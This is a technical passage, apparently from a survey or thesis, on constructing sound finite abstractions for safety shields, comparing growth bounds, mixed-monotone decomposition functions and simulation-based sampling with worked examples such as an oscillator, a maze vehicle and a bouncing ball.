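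For an obstacle in continuous space, the test can miss an overlap. Suppose the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and a cell spans x from 0.9 to 1.9 and y from −0.5 to 0.5. The disc crosses the cell's left side, but all four corners lie outside it, so with n = 2 the tool would label the cell safe. With n = 3, the sample at (0.9, 0) falls inside the disc. More samples make a miss less likely but don't rule it out, and a miss leaves unsafe states in a cell that the shield treats as safe. Enlarging the obstacle by slightly more than half the sample spacing in each direction restores the guarantee, because every point of the cell then has a sample close enough to detect the overlap.

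### The edge of the domain

The system can leave the domain, so the abstraction has to represent the outside somehow. Reissig and colleagues cover it with a few unbounded cells, which they call overflow symbols. No input is available there, so a play that enters one is lost. SCOTS handles such moves while it computes the transitions. For each cell and input u, its Algorithm 1 does the following:

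1. Compute where the cell's centre goes in one sampling period.
2. Put a box around that point, large enough to contain the successors of all states in the cell.
3. List every cell that meets the box, including overflow cells.
4. If the list contains an overflow cell, remove u from the cell. Otherwise store the list.

A cell that has lost all its inputs is removed at the start of the safety game, and its neighbours may then be removed too. The edge of the domain therefore acts as a wall, even if the real system could cross it safely. Suppose a car on an open road can brake at 1 m/s², and the grid ends at the 10-metre mark. At 4 m/s the car needs 8 metres to stop, so a shield would rule out that speed from the 2-metre mark onwards.

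The edge of the domain adds no restriction if it coincides with a real limit. For the landing aircraft, Reissig and colleagues set the domain to the permitted ranges of speed, flight-path angle and altitude, so leaving it was already forbidden. In SCOTS, however, the domain box limits the centres of the cells, and the outermost cells can extend beyond it by η/2. With the manual's aircraft settings, the lowest layer of cells reaches about 8 cm below altitude zero. If the domain is also meant to be the safe set, the user needs to apply INNER.

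If there is no natural limit, the designer has to make the domain large enough. The user notes for a later version of Rungger and Zamani's tool suggest simulating the system first to estimate the bounds, leaving room for the system to move, and making sure the domain contains all obstacles and safe sets.

Obstacles can be overflow cells too. In Rungger and Zamani's example of a vehicle in a maze, the abstraction had 37.3 million transitions and took 100 seconds to build with the obstacle cells in the grid. Treating them as overflow cut this to 19.0 million transitions and 53 seconds, and the time to compute the controller fell from 413 seconds to 210. But the transition table is then valid only for that maze.

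UPPAAL COSHY sends every simulated step that leaves the domain to a single dummy cell, from which the play never returns. The user chooses how to treat this cell:

- stop with an error, which is the default;
- count it as safe;
- count it as unsafe, as SCOTS does;
- let the tool decide by testing states outside the domain.

For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues limited the velocity to between −13 and 13 m/s and the height to between 0 and 11 m. A ball dropped from 11 m reaches 13 m/s while still about 2.4 m above the ground, so it leaves this domain before it lands. When the tool labelled the outside of the domain automatically, it tested states such as a stopped ball at a height of 22 m with a velocity of 26 m/s. No ball can be in that state, but it violates the safety condition, so the tool labelled the outside unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already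 fast, because the hit could send it out of the domain. Labelling the outside safe gave a more permissive shield without this restriction.

The permissive choice is reasonable here because a very fast ball is in no danger of stopping. An agent trained under that shield had no unsafe runs in 10,000 simulations. But in general, the dummy cell doesn't model what happens after the system leaves the domain, and the real system could return in a losing state. A designer who treats everything outside the domain as safe needs a separate argument that this won't happen.

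### Angles and other periodic variables

An angle has no edge, since a vehicle that turns past π continues from −π. Reissig and colleagues divide the full circle into 35 cells of width 2π/35 and treat copies of a cell that differ by whole turns as one cell. A successor box that extends past π then intersects the cells just above −π. The method requires the dynamics to repeat with the same period, and the cell width should divide the period exactly so that cells don't overlap where π meets −π.

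The SCOTS version of the example instead uses a grid from −π − 0.4 to π + 0.4 with cells 0.2 wide. This also gives 35 cells, but they are about 11% wider, and headings near ±π appear twice. A vehicle that keeps turning left eventually reaches the end of the grid, so a shield built this way would prevent it from circling indefinitely. The extra 0.4 is enough for the maze, where the vehicle only has to reach a target. Converting the measured angle back to the range from −π to π at run time wouldn't fix the grid, because the converted angle may fall in a cell that isn't among the successors in the abstraction, and then the soundness proof fails.

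The oscillator's polar grid also has an angle, which Brorholt and colleagues restrict to the half-open interval from −π to π. Their transformation converts each successor state to an angle in this range, so angles wrap around automatically.

### Variables left out of the grid

Each extra variable multiplies the number of cells, so designers leave out those that don't matter for safety. When UPPAAL COSHY simulates a step, it gives each omitted variable its value in the model's initial state. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues omit the counter of hits, which affects only the cost, and the clock that times the player's decisions, which is always zero when the player has to choose. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it always has the same value at decision time or only measures performance. They warn that omitting other variables can make the shield unsound.

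For example, suppose the grid contains a car's position but not its speed, and the car is at rest in the initial state. Every simulated step then starts from rest, so a car about to hit a wall at full speed looks as if it has barely begun to move, and the shield would allow it to accelerate.

Letting the omitted variable take any value in its range, as if an adversary chose it, makes the abstraction sound again. But if the speed can be anything up to 20 m/s and the sampling period is half a second, the car may move almost 10 metres in one period even while braking. All positions within that distance of the wall are then losing, and so are those from which the car can reach them in the next period. The losing region spreads back along the whole road because the abstraction omits the speed and so cannot represent that braking slows the car down.

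## Computing successor cells with growth bounds

Once the cells have labels, the next step is to find where each input can take the states in each cell. A cell contains infinitely many states, so a tool can't simulate them all. SCOTS simulates only the state at the cell's centre, then bounds how far any other state in the cell could end up from the point the centre state reaches. The growth bound, β, is the function that gives this upper bound.

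### From a cell to a box

As described for the edge of the domain, Algorithm 1 of Rungger and Zamani puts a box around the point that the centre reaches and lists the cells that the box meets. What remains is the size of the box. Let r = η/2 be the half-width of a cell, a vector with one entry per coordinate, and let z again be the bound on the sensor error. Write φ(τ, c, u) for the state that the undisturbed system reaches from c after holding input u for one period τ. For a cell with centre c and an input u, the algorithm computes the box in three steps:

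1. Enlarge the radius: r' = β(r + z, u).
2. Move the centre: c' = φ(τ, c, u).
3. Take the box with centre c' and half-width r' + z.

The sensor error z appears twice because the true state may lie up to z outside the cell that the sensor reports, and the next reading may be off by up to z again. With a perfect sensor, the half-width of the box is β(r, u).

Reissig and colleagues define a growth bound by two conditions. First, a larger r never gives a smaller β(r, u). Second, for every trajectory ξ of the disturbed system and every starting point p in the region that the grid covers,

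|ξ(τ) − φ(τ, p, u)| ≤ β(|ξ(0) − p|, u),

where the inequality holds in each coordinate separately. Soundness follows directly. Every state of the cell is at most r away from c, so after one period it is at most β(r, u) away from c'. The box therefore contains every real successor, and the list of cells misses none.

The method takes little computation. All cells have the same size, so a tool needs to compute β(r, u) only once per input. For each cell and input, it then computes one trajectory and searches for the cells that overlap a box.

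### From derivatives to a growth bound

The usual growth bound comes from the Jacobian of f, the matrix of partial derivatives. Its entry Dⱼfᵢ measures how strongly coordinate j affects the rate of change of coordinate i. For each input u, the designer needs a matrix L(u) with

- Lᵢᵢ(u) ≥ Dᵢfᵢ(x, u) on the diagonal, and
- Lᵢⱼ(u) ≥ |Dⱼfᵢ(x, u)| off the diagonal,

for every state x that the system may pass through. If the disturbance adds at most wᵢ to the rate of change of coordinate i, then

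β(r, u) = e^{L(u)τ} r + ∫₀^τ e^{L(u)s} w ds

is a growth bound. The exponential here is that of a matrix, defined by the same power series as the ordinary one. An equivalent recipe is to start with ζ = r and let it evolve by dζ/dt = L(u)ζ + w for one period. The final value of ζ is β(r, u).

To see why the diagonal keeps its sign, compare two trajectories x and y under the same input. By the mean value theorem, the rates of change of coordinate i differ by

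Σⱼ Dⱼfᵢ(p)(xⱼ − yⱼ)

for some point p on the line between x and y. Suppose xᵢ is larger than yᵢ (otherwise swap the two). The term with j = i then has a known sign, and a negative derivative really does pull the trajectories together. In the other terms, xⱼ − yⱼ could be positive or negative, so the bound has to assume the worse case and use the absolute value.

For example, under dx/dt = −x the distance between any two trajectories shrinks. The formula gives L = −1, so after one unit of time the box is 0.37 times as wide as the cell, which is exact. Taking the absolute value of the diagonal entry would give L = 1 and a box 2.72 times as wide as the cell. The formula gives the tightest possible box for any undisturbed linear system whose off-diagonal entries are all non-negative, which includes every such system with one state variable.

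The vector w can also cover actuator errors. In the aircraft-landing example of Reissig and colleagues, the thrust may be off by 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by a quarter of a degree. They calculated that these errors change the acceleration by at most 0.108 m/s² and the rate at which the flight path turns by at most 0.002 radians a second, and used these numbers as w. The bound then holds even if the errors vary during the period.

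The formula requires f to be differentiable in the state. It doesn't cover the moment when a ball hits the floor and its velocity jumps, or a simulator whose equations the designer can't see.

### Why the bound needs an enclosure

The matrix L has to bound the derivatives everywhere the trajectories go during the period, which may be well outside the cell where they start. For example, let dx/dt = x², with the cell from 0.9 to 1 and τ = 0.5. The derivative of x² is 2x, which is at most 2 in this cell. With L = 2, the growth bound is e × 0.05 ≈ 0.136. The centre moves from 0.95 to about 1.81, so the box runs from 1.67 to 1.95. But the state 0.9 moves to 1.64 and the state 1 moves to 2, both outside the box. An abstraction built this way could lack real transitions, so its shield would no longer be safe.

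The trajectories in this example reach 2, where the derivative is 4. With L = 4 the box runs from 1.44 to 2.18, which is wide but sound. Reissig and colleagues therefore require an a priori enclosure, a set known in advance to contain every trajectory for the whole period. This set must also be convex, because the mean value theorem uses a point on the line between two states.

This looks circular, since finding the enclosure seems to require the trajectories that it is supposed to bound. Macoveiciuc (2024), in *Computational Efficiency in Symbolic Optimal Control*, gives the procedure that the software package ABS uses to get around this:

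1. Start with the box of all initial states as the first guess.
2. Find the range of f over the current guess and all inputs, and add the disturbance.
3. Multiply this range by the interval from 0 to τ, which gives all the displacements possible within one period.
4. Add the displacements to the initial box. If the result fits inside the current guess, it is an enclosure. If not, make it the new guess and return to step 2.

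The procedure can fail even when an enclosure exists. In the example above, the upper end of the guess goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.1, 3.3 and 6.3 and keeps growing, although no trajectory passes 2 within the period. With a period of 0.2, the upper end settles at about 1.38, compared with a true maximum of 1.25. With a period of 1 or more, no bounded enclosure exists, because the trajectory from x = 1 escapes to infinity at time 1. Reissig and colleagues note that interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers, usually returns an unbounded set in such cases.

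ABS computes one enclosure for the whole domain and all inputs. This is convenient, but the bound for each cell then has to account for derivatives that may occur only far from that cell.

### One radius per coordinate, one bound per input

A simpler bound on the drift would multiply the largest error in any coordinate by a single constant. Reissig and colleagues tested how much precision matters, using a vehicle that must patrol forever between two regions of a maze. The state is the position (x₁, x₂) and the heading x₃. The cells measure 0.2 by 0.2 by 2π/35, and the sampling period is 0.3. Speed and steering angle each take seven values from −0.9 to 0.9, which gives 49 inputs.

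An error in position stays the same as the vehicle moves, and so does an error in heading, because all vehicles with the same input turn at the same rate. Only one kind of error spreads: a wrong heading leads to a wrong position. So L has just two non-zero entries, both equal to

ℓ(u) = |u₁| √(1 + tan²(u₂)/4),

where u₁ is the speed and u₂ the steering angle. The growth bound adds τ·ℓ(u)·r₃ to each position radius and leaves the heading radius alone.

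The position radius stays at 0.1 for a stationary vehicle and grows to 0.129 at full speed with the sharpest steering. A single constant derived from the same matrix would have to be 1.32, which makes every radius 0.132. The box would then be 47% too wide in the heading, where the error does not grow. Such a constant also mixes metres with radians, so its quality depends on the choice of units.

The researchers then kept the coordinates separate but used the largest ℓ for every input, so the growth bound no longer depended on the input. This bound is still valid.

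| Growth bound | Transitions | Patrol controller |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each input | 37,266,181 | found |
| Worst case over all inputs | 43,288,873 | none exists on the abstraction |

The average number of transitions per cell and input rose by only 16%, from 8.4 to 9.7, but this made the problem unsolvable.

A slightly larger radius can rule out a useful input, as in the case of a vehicle next to a wall. Suppose the vehicle is in the row of cells beside the wall, heads about 10 degrees away from it, and drives straight at the lowest speed, 0.3. The centre of the cell moves 0.016 away from the wall. With the input's own bound, the radius is 0.108, so the box extends 0.092 from the old centre towards the wall, short of the cell's edge at 0.1. With the worst-case bound, the radius is 0.129, so the box extends 0.113 towards the wall and the successors include the obstacle's cells. The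 abstraction then rules out the input, although every heading in this cell points away from the wall. The vehicle could still leave at speed 0.6, but a narrow passage may not have room for that.

The experiment shows that a correct bound that looks only slightly worse can change the outcome. A safety shield built with the looser bound would not necessarily be empty, since patrolling is harder than staying safe: the vehicle has to make progress through the maze as well as avoid the walls. Making the bound depend on the input adds almost no computation, because it takes 49 evaluations of the formula instead of one.

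### A rotation that the formula treats as an expansion

Off the diagonal, the absolute values can be expensive. Consider again the oscillator whose states circle the origin,

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁,

with τ = 1.2. The dot stands for the rate of change. The Jacobian has the off-diagonal entries 1 and −1, but in L both become 1. The growth bound therefore describes a different system, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁, in which an error in one coordinate feeds the other and is fed by it in turn.

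For a square cell with radius r in both coordinates, the formula gives

β = (cosh 1.2 + sinh 1.2) r = e^{1.2} r ≈ 3.32r.

The true image is the same square rotated by 69 degrees. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has radius (cos 1.2 + sin 1.2) r ≈ 1.29r. On a large enough grid, a box of that size overlaps about 5.3 cells on average, while the growth bound's box overlaps about 18.7.

A finer grid doesn't improve this ratio, since the factor 3.32 is the same for every r. Applying the formula over several shorter steps within the period doesn't help either, because the factors multiply to e^{1.2} again. But if the controller itself decides more often, the loss per decision is small. With the satellite model's period of 0.05, the growth bound's factor is 1.051 and the best possible factor is 1.049.

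The polar grid mentioned earlier avoids this loss too, because the Jacobian is zero in polar coordinates and β(r, u) = r.

Algorithm 1 works with any method that encloses the image of a cell. The local linearisation of Li and colleagues, for example, stores the image as a zonotope, a shape with flat sides that can tilt with the flow. The oscillator is already linear, so this gives exactly the rotated square, though it takes more computation per cell than a growth bound. In their test, Li and colleagues got 4 successors where a looser method gave 49, but the looser method was a Lyapunov-type bound, so the result doesn't measure the advantage over SCOTS. Decomposition functions can also be used. They keep upright boxes but make better use of the signs of the Jacobian's entries.

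### Tighter successors without more cells

Reissig and colleagues suggest a way to tighten the result while still using growth bounds, which is to split a cell into smaller boxes only while computing its image. The tool moves the centre of each piece, enlarges its smaller radius, and lists every cell that any of the resulting boxes touches. It stores the combined list for the original cell. The result is still sound because every state of the cell lies in some piece.

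For the oscillator, the outer radius of the combined image shrinks like this:

| Pieces per side | Trajectories per cell and input | Outer radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.32r |
| 2 | 4 | 2.31r |
| 4 | 16 | 1.80r |
| 10 | 100 | 1.50r |

Doubling the number of pieces per side halves the excess over 1.29r. The combined image also follows the tilted square more closely than a single box, so it may avoid cells near the box's corners.

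Splitting cells takes more computing time, because with k pieces per side and n state variables, each combination of cell and input needs kⁿ trajectories. The final table has no more cells than before, and usually fewer transitions. A designer can limit the extra computing time by splitting only the coordinates whose errors spread. For the vehicle, splitting the heading into two pieces halves the amount that β adds to each piece, but splitting the position would not help.

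Like any tighter bound, splitting removes only transitions that no state of the cell can make.

ABS can also drop spurious transitions with a method that was developed to save memory. To find the cells that can reach a given cell, it runs the system backwards in time, with a growth bound for −f. If the forward box from C touches C' but the backward box from C' doesn't touch C, the transition from C to C' must be spurious, because each box contains every state the system can really reach in that direction of time. By a theorem in Macoveiciuc's dissertation, the winning region found with this method is at least as large as the one found with forward boxes alone. The gain is modest for the oscillator, where checking every transition would remove about 13% of the successors on average. The backward boxes there are as oversized as the forward ones, but tilted relative to them.

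### What the numerical errors mean for the proof

The soundness argument assumes exact values of φ and β, but SCOTS approximates both with an ordinary Runge–Kutta scheme, which makes a small error at each time step. The code for the vehicle uses five steps of 0.06 per period. Rungger notes that the tool doesn't use validated numerics, which would also compute a guaranteed bound on the error.

For the vehicle, the classical fourth-order scheme with steps of 0.06 puts the position off by at most a few billionths, which is tiny compared with the cell width of 0.2. But an error of any size can make the computation miss a successor if the box ends very close to a cell's edge. Strictly speaking, the soundness proof therefore covers the mathematical construction but not the table that SCOTS writes to disk. A designer could make the proof cover the table too by adding a margin to r' that exceeds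 the numerical error, but this requires a proven bound on that error.

A mistake in L is probably the greater danger. In SCOTS, the user works out the derivatives, bounds them by hand and enters the result. If one entry is too small, the program still runs and returns a controller. Rungger and Zamani planned to support users with automatic differentiation. In the 2017 version, the user still has to supply L, but the aircraft example includes helper programs that compute an enclosure and a growth bound with VNODE-LP, a solver based on interval arithmetic. The main program still computes the trajectories of the cell centres with an ordinary solver.

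ABS automates more of this. The user supplies f, and the package derives the Jacobian and bounds it with interval arithmetic. It approximates trajectories by Taylor polynomials and computes in advance bounds on the approximation and rounding errors, both for the trajectories and for the growth bound. With these error bounds switched on, the guarantee is meant to cover the computed table as well.

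The error bounds were often too pessimistic to use. Macoveiciuc set them to zero in four of the dissertation's seven examples, including all three with four state variables. In those four examples, ABS removes the risk of a manual error in L, but its results, like those of SCOTS, depend on unverified numerical accuracy. ROCS, another tool in the comparison, uses interval arithmetic throughout the synthesis, which Macoveiciuc says can make it considerably slower than programs that use ordinary floating-point numbers.

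## Tighter successor boxes from mixed-monotone decomposition

A growth bound discards the signs of the off-diagonal derivatives. A decomposition function uses them and often gives a smaller box, while the rest of Algorithm 1 stays the same.

### Bounding a cell from two corners

For a fixed input u, the sampled map h(x) = φ(τ, x, u) takes a state x to the state one period later. For vectors, x ≤ y means the inequality holds in every coordinate, and [a, b] is the box with lowest corner a and highest corner b.

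The map h is monotone if x ≤ y implies h(x) ≤ h(y). The image of [a, b] then lies in [h(a), h(b)], and no smaller box contains it, because h(a) and h(b) are both successors. But the map for a pendulum near its lowest point isn't monotone, because a larger angle now means a lower velocity a moment later.

A map is mixed monotone if it has a decomposition function, a function g(x, y) of two states with three properties:

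- g(x, x) = h(x);
- increasing x never decreases g;
- increasing y never increases g.

The image of the cell then satisfies h([a, b]) ⊆ [g(a, b), g(b, a)]. The proof is one chain of inequalities, valid for every x with a ≤ x ≤ b:

g(a, b) ≤ g(x, b) ≤ g(x, x) = h(x) ≤ g(b, x) ≤ g(b, a).

*Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems* (Coogan and Arcak, 2015) builds an abstraction algorithm on this result. The algorithm evaluates g twice for each cell and input, whatever the number of state variables. Disturbances that range over a box count as extra coordinates. If the disturbance set is a union of several boxes, the algorithm needs two evaluations for each box.

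### Three ways to build the function

The simplest construction applies when each partial derivative of h keeps one sign throughout the cell. To get coordinate i of g, take the formula for hᵢ and replace each variable by its value in x if hᵢ increases with it, or by its value in y if hᵢ decreases with it. Coogan and Arcak illustrate this with a map on non-negative numbers,

x₁⁺ = 5x₁ − x₂³ + 5d₁², x₂⁺ = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 6d₁d₂,

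where d₁ and d₂ are disturbances between 0 and 0.3. Take the cell with x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from 0.3 to 1. The first coordinate is lowest at x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 1 and d₁ = 0, which gives 2, and highest at the opposite extremes, which gives 5.423. The second ranges from 0.36 to 4 in the same way. The system can reach all four of these values, so the box is the smallest possible.

The four values come from four different corners of the cell. If h has an explicit formula, a program only has to substitute different numbers. If h comes from a differential equation, each corner needs its own trajectory, so a system with n state variables may need 2n trajectories per cell and input. But neighbouring cells share corners, so a program that stores its results needs only about one trajectory per grid point and input.

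If a derivative changes sign within the cell, a correction term can restore the required properties. Coogan (2020), in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, gives the general formula. For one variable whose derivative h′ lies between −p and q, with p and q non-negative, the designer can use either

g(x, y) = h(x) + p(x − y) or g(x, y) = h(y) + q(x − y),

and would normally choose the one with the smaller constant.

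The correction can be large. One of Coogan's examples contains the function x² + 2 on a domain from −5 to 5, where its derivative ranges from −10 to 10. On a cell from −0.5 to 0.5, the function takes values from 2 to 2.25, but the formula with p = q = 10 gives −7.75 to 12.25. Using the derivative bounds for that cell alone, −1 and 1, narrows the result to 1.25 to 3.25.

Bounding the derivatives separately in each cell therefore gives tighter intervals. For a cell 0.1 wide around zero, the domain-wide bounds give an interval 2 wide, and the local bounds give one 0.02 wide. As the grid gets finer, the local correction shrinks with the square of the cell size, while the domain-wide correction shrinks only in proportion to the cell size.

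The third construction gives the smallest box by definition. Yang and Ozay (2019), in *Tight decomposition functions for mixed monotonicity*, set

gᵢ(x, y) = the minimum of hᵢ over [x, y] if x ≤ y, and the maximum of hᵢ over [y, x] if y ≤ x,

and extend this to pairs that are not ordered either way. The construction works for every map whose extreme values are well defined. Nearly every system that anyone would want to shield is therefore mixed monotone, so the label doesn't tell a designer whether the method will be useful. Evaluating this g means finding the extremes of h over the cell, which is the problem that g was supposed to avoid. Yang and Ozay conclude that the speed comes from additional properties such as derivatives with fixed signs, for which their g reduces to the first construction.

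Other shortcuts exist for particular formulas. *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions* (2023) builds a sum's decomposition function from those of its terms, and warns that decomposition functions simple enough to evaluate usually aren't tight. For example, x² − x ranges from −0.25 to 0 when x is between 0 and 1. Bounding x² and −x separately gives −1 to 1, because the lower bound uses x = 0 for x² and x = 1 for −x. *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability* (2021) looks for the tightest decomposition function in a computable family that uses additive corrections.

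### What a tight box can still contain

"Tight" means that no smaller upright box contains the image. The image may still fill only a small part of it. Take the monotone map

h(x₁, x₂) = (10x₁, 10x₁ + x₂)

and square cells of width 1. The image of a cell is a thin slanted parallelogram with area 10, and the smallest box around it measures 10 by 11. Averaged over positions of the grid, the parallelogram overlaps 32 cells and the box overlaps 132. A shield built from the tight box would therefore have to allow for about 100 successors that no state in the cell can reach.

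The box is also guaranteed to be tight for only one application of the map. Coogan notes that computing a second box from the first generally gives a loose bound for two steps. Splitting a sampling period into several shorter steps and computing a box after each one can therefore make the final box larger.

### The rotation, before and after sampling

The oscillator ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ shows why it matters whether the designer decomposes the sampled map or the differential equation. After a period τ, the sampled map gives

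x₁⁺ = x₁ cos τ + x₂ sin τ, x₂⁺ = −x₁ sin τ + x₂ cos τ.

At τ = 1.2 both the sine and the cosine are positive, so the only negative derivative is that of x₂⁺ with respect to x₁. The sign construction gives

g(x, y) = (x₁ cos τ + x₂ sin τ, −y₁ sin τ + x₂ cos τ).

For a square cell with half-width r, this gives the smallest possible box, with a half-width of about 1.29r.

The alternative is to decompose the differential equation and follow the lower corner a and upper corner b of a box through the period. Coogan calls the enlarged system, which has twice as many variables, the embedding system. For the oscillator it is

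ȧ₁ = a₂, ȧ₂ = −b₁, ḃ₁ = b₂, ḃ₂ = −a₁.

Let ρ = (b − a)/2 be the half-width. Subtracting the equations gives ρ̇₁ = ρ₂ and ρ̇₂ = ρ₁, so each half-width grows to e^{1.2} r ≈ 3.32r, the same as under the growth bound.

The table shows how many successor cells each method lists on average. The last column counts the cells that the rotated square itself overlaps.

| Sampling period | Growth bound or decomposed differential equation | Decomposed sampled map | True image |
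|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.21 | 4.20 | 4.10 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 1.2 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

The embedding system moves each side of the box at the worst rate anywhere on that side. In effect, it puts a new axis-aligned box around the states at every instant, and each new box includes corners that no trajectory has reached. The sampled map instead rotates the square for the whole period before putting one box around the result.

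A better decomposition of the same differential equation wouldn't help. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (Abate, Dutreix and Coogan, 2020) proves that every differential equation with a Lipschitz right-hand side (one whose rate of change between nearby states is bounded) has a tight decomposition. In continuous time, however, "tight" means only that no other decomposition of the equation gives a smaller box. The oscillator's decomposition above is already tight in this sense, but its box is still 2.6 times as wide as necessary.

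*Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) gets smaller sets for some systems by first applying a linear change of coordinates. No fixed linear change can stop the widening for the oscillator, because the two variables still affect each other with opposite signs in the new coordinates.

Decomposing the differential equation gives the smallest possible box when reversing the signs of some coordinates makes every cross-effect non-negative. Every system with one state variable meets this condition because it has no cross-effects. For dx/dt = x² with the cell from 0.9 to 1 and a period of 0.5, the method follows the two ends of the cell and gives the exact range, 1.64 to 2. The growth bound gave 1.44 to 2.18 and also needed an enclosure.

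### Bounding the sampled map's derivatives

A designer who can choose should therefore decompose the sampled map. This is easy for a linear system, because the map is a matrix and the designer can see the signs of its entries. A nonlinear system usually has no formula for h, so the designer needs bounds on the sensitivity matrix, which describes how the state at the end of the period changes with the starting state.

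*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019), a paper on a Matlab library of box methods, describes two ways to get these bounds. The first applies interval arithmetic to bounds on the Jacobian of the differential equation, which gives a guaranteed result that tends to be too pessimistic. The second computes the sensitivity at sample points and then searches for states that violate the bounds found so far. Its estimates are much better but not guaranteed, so a shield built on them would lose its soundness proof.

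*Interval Reachability Analysis using Second-Order Sensitivity* (2019) restores the guarantee by also bounding how fast the sensitivity changes between sample points. In general, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but the user can reduce the computation by accepting looser bounds.

The sampled method also assumes that disturbances stay constant during each period. The embedding system can directly handle disturbances that vary, such as wind gusts. A designer can still use the sampled method for these by computing the box without the disturbance and then widening it by β(0, u), the growth bound for two trajectories that start from the same state. For the oscillator at τ = 1.2, a disturbance of up to w in each rate of change adds 2.32w to each half-width.

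### Measured speed

Coogan and Arcak tested their algorithm on two models. The first describes larvae, pupae and adults in a population of flour beetles. They divided its three-dimensional state space into 2,376 cells and built the abstraction in less than a second. A model checker then took 103 seconds to verify that the larvae recover from low numbers.

The second model has eight queues of cars at two traffic lights. Its abstraction had 3,600 cells, an average of fewer than three intervals per queue, and took 43.8 seconds to build. This coarse grid was still enough to find a controller that meets requirements on queue lengths and on how often the cross streets get a green light. The boxes were therefore tight enough for this task, but Coogan and Arcak didn't try another bound on the same grid, so the result doesn't show how many transitions the decomposition avoided.

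Meyer and colleagues did compare several methods on one system, a road that splits in two. They timed the calculation of a single box on a laptop:

| Method | 3 road links | 99 road links |
|---|---|---|
| Growth bound | 0.13 s | 0.37 s |
| Decomposed differential equation | 0.05 s | 4.4 s |
| Decomposed sampled map, interval arithmetic | 0.28 s | 338 s |
| Decomposed sampled map, sampled sensitivities | 7.0 s | not run |

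No grid could cover 99 variables, since even two intervals per variable would give about 6 × 10²⁹ cells. The times for three links are more relevant to shields. At 0.05 seconds per box, a million combinations of cell and input would take about 14 hours, and at 7 seconds, 81 days. However, the interval calculation, which took 332 of the 338 seconds in the 99-link test, needs to run only once rather than for each cell, because it depends on domain-wide Jacobian bounds.

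The researchers plotted the boxes alongside 1,000 simulated successors but did not report the boxes' sizes or how many grid cells they would overlap, so their table ranks the methods only by speed.

They also tried CORA, a tool that uses zonotopes, on a smoothed version of the three-link model. After five hours it had covered only 18.3 of the 30 simulated seconds. They note that other settings might have helped. Their starting box was also up to 120 vehicles wide, which made the problem harder for a method that relies on local linearisation, so zonotopes may do much better on small grid cells.

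### When another bound is better

Growth bounds are simple to compute. They are a sensible first choice when the period is short, as the first row of the oscillator table suggests, or when errors in different coordinates hardly affect each other.

They can also give smaller boxes where a derivative changes sign. For x² + 2 on the cell from −0.5 to 0.5, the value at the centre is 2 and the derivative is at most 1 in absolute value, so every value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. This interval is half as wide as the one from the corrected decomposition. If computing both boxes is practical, a program can keep their intersection, which still contains every real successor.

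Any upright box around a long, slanted image such as the parallelogram above also covers a lot of space outside it, so the zonotopes of Li and colleagues or the polytopes of Peper and colleagues are likely to remove more transitions. But boxes allow each coordinate to be treated separately, which *Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction* (Gruber, Kim and Arcak, 2017) uses to speed up the construction when each variable depends on only a few others.

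Spurious transitions can also be reduced by changing the control law instead of the bound. *Abstraction of Continuous-time Systems Based on Feedback Controllers and Mixed Monotonicity* replaces constant inputs with feedback rules that steer the states of a cell towards fewer successor cells. The abstraction keeps the same number of cells but has fewer transitions, and for some systems each pair of cell and input has only one successor. A shield built on this abstraction would have to allow or block whole feedback rules, so it suits a learning agent only if the agent can choose among them.

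Before working on a tighter bound, a designer can check how many of the listed successors are real. Abate and colleagues use a decomposition of the time-reversed system to find a box that lies inside the true image. Any grid cell that overlaps this inner box is a real successor, and no sound bound could remove it. The test may leave many successors undecided. For the oscillator at τ = 1.2, the inner box has a half-width of only 0.30r, although a box with a half-width of 0.77r would fit inside the image, and the test confirms on average 1.7 of the 4.6 real successors.

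## Estimating transitions by simulation

Growth bounds and decomposition functions are awkward to apply when a ball hits the floor in the middle of a period, but a simulator can handle the bounce without difficulty. Some shield builders therefore simulate the system from a few points in each cell and list the cells where the simulations end.

Brorholt and colleagues liken their 2023 algorithm to the "barbaric method", a term they credit to Oded Maler. For a cell with k state variables and an action u, it does the following:

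1. Place nᵏ points in the cell, n along each dimension, as UPPAAL COSHY does to label cells.
2. From each point, apply u and simulate one sampling period.
3. List every cell in which at least one simulation ends.

The safety game then runs on these lists as before. With n = 4, the bouncing ball needs 16 simulations per cell and action, and a system with four state variables needs 256. With cells of width 0.01 and n = 4, computing the ball's shield took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours using the reachability tool JuliaReach.

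The ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce, so the simulation has to account for this randomness. The 2023 paper suggests treating the random number as one more dimension and placing points along it too. If the designer knows the worst value, which for the ball is the largest loss of speed, the simulation can use that value alone.

Both options meant writing the sampling code by hand for each model. Brorholt and colleagues wanted UPPAAL COSHY to be automatic, but found it difficult to detect randomness in UPPAAL's rich modelling language. The tool therefore lets the simulator draw the random numbers, and the user sets how many times, m, to repeat the simulation from each point. This also works for unbounded distributions. The tool no longer needs a fixed sampling period, because it simulates until the controller next has a choice.

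Random draws can miss rare outcomes. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of leading to a losing cell from any starting point. A two-dimensional cell with n = 3 and m = 20 gets 180 simulations, and the chance that all of them miss this outcome is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. If a thousand cells had such an outcome, the simulations would miss the transition in about 160 of them.

### Missed transitions

Sampling can miss successors but, unlike growth bounds, cannot add spurious ones if the simulator is accurate. Missing successors leave the adversary in the game with fewer moves than it should have, which can enlarge the winning region but not shrink it. The shield may then allow an action that takes the system out of that region.

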